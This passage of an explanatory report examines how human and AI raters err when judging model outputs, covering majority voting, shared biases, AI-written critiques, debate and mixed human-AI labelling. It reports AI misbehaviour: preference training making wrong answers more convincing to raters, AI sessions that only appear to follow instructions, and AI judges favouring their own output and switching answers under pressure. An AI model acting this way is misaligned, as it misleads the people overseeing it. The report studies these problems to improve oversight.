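| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In four of the five groups, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If each person had a 54.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of 101 people would accept it about 80% of the time, so adding annotators would make the result worse. The chance probably varied by problem, though, and a vote would still catch the errors that most people noticed. Each percentage in the last column comes from only about 100 judgements, so it could easily be off by 10 points.

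People do much better when they can check an answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 university students, who had passed a test of mathematical skill, to judge a model's answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, so the justification did not help them. At this level of accuracy, a vote would work well as long as the students' mistakes were independent.

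Zhu and colleagues also found signs that preference training makes errors harder to see. They had AI raters judge one model's answers to grade-school arithmetic problems at successive stages of the model's training. When the raters had accepted a wrong answer without seeing its justification, reading the justification helped them catch the error in 72% of cases before preference training and 60% after it. If human annotators respond the same way, rewarding models for convincing them could gradually undermine the premise that the true answer is the most common one.

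Reputation can also cause errors that annotators share. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six models, after a web page described it accurately or as a stronger or weaker model. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. Whether the model had met a person's expectations predicted how their rating changed, with a standardised effect of about 0.5, but how well the tasks went did not.

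In this experiment, different people received different descriptions. If all annotators have heard the same praise for a model, their ratings are biased in the same direction and voting cannot correct the bias. Hiding the model's name should remove most of this bias, unless people recognise the model from its style. Participants also rated a model as a whole, so the result applies less directly to comparisons between two anonymous answers.

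In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and judged whether the AI had really followed its instructions, had partly followed them, or had only appeared to. The AI had really followed them in 15 sessions, and the majority vote identified none of these. The task was deliberately hard, and the volunteers agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance. If a majority means at least six of the ten votes, random guessing among the three labels would also miss all 15 sessions about 30% of the time. If it means the most common label, guessing would miss them all only about 0.2% of the time, so the volunteers almost certainly leaned towards a wrong label.

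Voting can magnify a small prejudice that annotators share. Suppose half of annotators call a comment toxic, but 60% do when the writer's profile picture suggests a particular ethnicity. The picture raises the chance that the majority vote is "toxic" from 50% to 60% with one annotator, to about 75% with 11 and to about 98% with 101. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues found this kind of inflation in simulations of majority voting (*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, 2023). The bias was weaker, but did not disappear, when annotators compared two comments at a time and a chess-style rating system turned the comparisons into scores.

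### Better annotators and better evidence

More knowledgeable annotators make fewer random mistakes and avoid errors that laypeople share because they all lack the same knowledge. In the study by Palod and colleagues, among participants who saw only the model's answer, those who said they immediately knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. This comparison relies on people's own claims about a small number of problems, and the study was not a trial of professional experts. Experts who trained in the same way may also share blind spots, and expertise helps less when a model's work is too hard for any of them to check.

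AI-written critiques are meant to reduce errors that annotators share, since they can point out a flaw that every annotator missed. In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people arguments for and against an answer reduced their acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% and raised overall accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. With groups of 25, a difference of this size could be due to chance. Showing the full reasoning raised overall accuracy by the same amount, but mainly because people accepted more correct answers. The two-sided arguments seemed to help most with people who thought they could solve a problem given more time. Their accuracy was 64%, compared with 47% for similar people who saw only the answer.

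A critique needs to contain new information. Zhu and colleagues had a model compare its solution with other attempts at the same arithmetic problem and rewrite its justification to show any inconsistencies. AI raters then caught 61% of one model's wrong answers that had previously fooled them, up from 42%. For questions of fact, adding the results of an outside fact-check raised the figure for another model from 29% to 51%. Rewriting the arithmetic justifications in a more professional style lowered the share of errors caught by 8 to 19 percentage points.

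In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Debate, too, is meant to reduce shared error, by giving each model a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help. The debaters could quote from the story, which gave the judges evidence they could rely on.

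Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Jones and colleagues found little sign of this when a single adviser argued without an opponent. Advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage only when people were already confident in their own answer. Using debate to oversee AI therefore depends heavily on whether an opponent restores that advantage in subjects without a text to quote.

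Combining human and AI ratings reduces random error most reliably, because AI raters are consistent and cheap. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that disagreed with a reward model, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries. A chatbot trained on the changed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), AI annotators guided by human labels and similar past examples matched a trusted set of labels more often than people or AI alone. People also produced the trusted labels, so the comparison could not reveal errors they shared with the other annotators.

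Combining AI raters with people reduces shared error only where the two make different mistakes, and AI raters have weaknesses of their own. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. When Wu told AI judges that the answer they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider, the median judge switched to that answer 91% of the time. More AI votes would not correct either tendency if most of the judges have it.

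Developers can check both people and AI raters with items whose answers are known. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, people could not tell the two advisers apart. Developers can provide this feedback by mixing in problems already solved by other means, such as code they can run or predictions whose outcome is known. These items also reveal errors that raters share, but the results apply to harder work only if people make the same kinds of mistakes on both.
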